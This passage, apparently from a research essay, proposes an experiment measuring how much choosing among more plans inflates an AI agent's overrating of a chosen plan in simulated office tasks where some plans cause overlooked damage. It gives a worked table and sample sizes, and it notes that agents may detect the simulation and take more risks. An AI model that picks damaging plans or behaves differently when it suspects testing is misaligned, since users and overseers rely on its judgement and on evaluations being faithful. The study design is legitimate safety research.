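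### An experiment that would isolate selection error

None of these tests varied the number of plans an agent chose from. Hu and Tang measured selection error in self-improvement loops, where test scores ranked the options, but the agent on the server has to rely on its own judgment. An experiment could measure how much selection adds to that agent's errors.

1. Researchers build simulated office tasks, such as clearing the full server, in which some plans do damage that is easy to overlook. For each task, a model writes 32 plans. The researchers carry out every plan in the simulation to find its true value, counting both the benefit and any damage.
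2. Separate copies of the model estimate the plans' values, each copy seeing only one plan. They do this before anyone chooses, so the number of plans can't affect the estimates.
3. The researchers draw 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the plans at random, and a program picks the one with the highest estimate.
4. They subtract the true value of that plan from its estimate and average the results for each number of plans.

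Suppose the plans are equally good, the estimates have 15 points of noise, and general overconfidence, where present, adds 10 points to every estimate. The average overrating would then be as follows.

| Plans to choose from | Overconfidence only | Selection error only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 8 | 10 | 21 | 31 |
| 16 | 10 | 26 | 36 |
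| 32 | 10 | 31 | 41 |

The average overrating of a single plan measures general overconfidence, and any increase when the agent chooses among eight plans measures selection error. The increase would be smaller if the plans differed in value. A fresh estimate of the chosen plan should bring the overrating back to 10 points, unless the copies share a misconception about that plan. If individual results have a standard deviation of 50 points, about 90 trials with one plan and 90 with eight would usually detect a difference of 21 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 1,600 of each.

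The next step is to let an agent choose a plan, with the option of asking first. It should always see all 32 plans, with a note of which ones are available, so that having more options doesn't also mean having more to read. The researchers would record its estimates, then show it the measured damage from its chosen plan and let it decide again. Counting harmful choices wouldn't be enough, because an indifferent agent with more plans is also more likely to find one that finishes the job. To check for motivated reasoning, the researchers could assign some agents a plan at random, let them start work, and compare their estimates with those of copies that had not started.

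The agents may notice that the tasks are simulated and take more risks as a result. But this alone shouldn't make an agent with 32 plans overrate its choice more than an agent with two, because they would all be in the same simulation.
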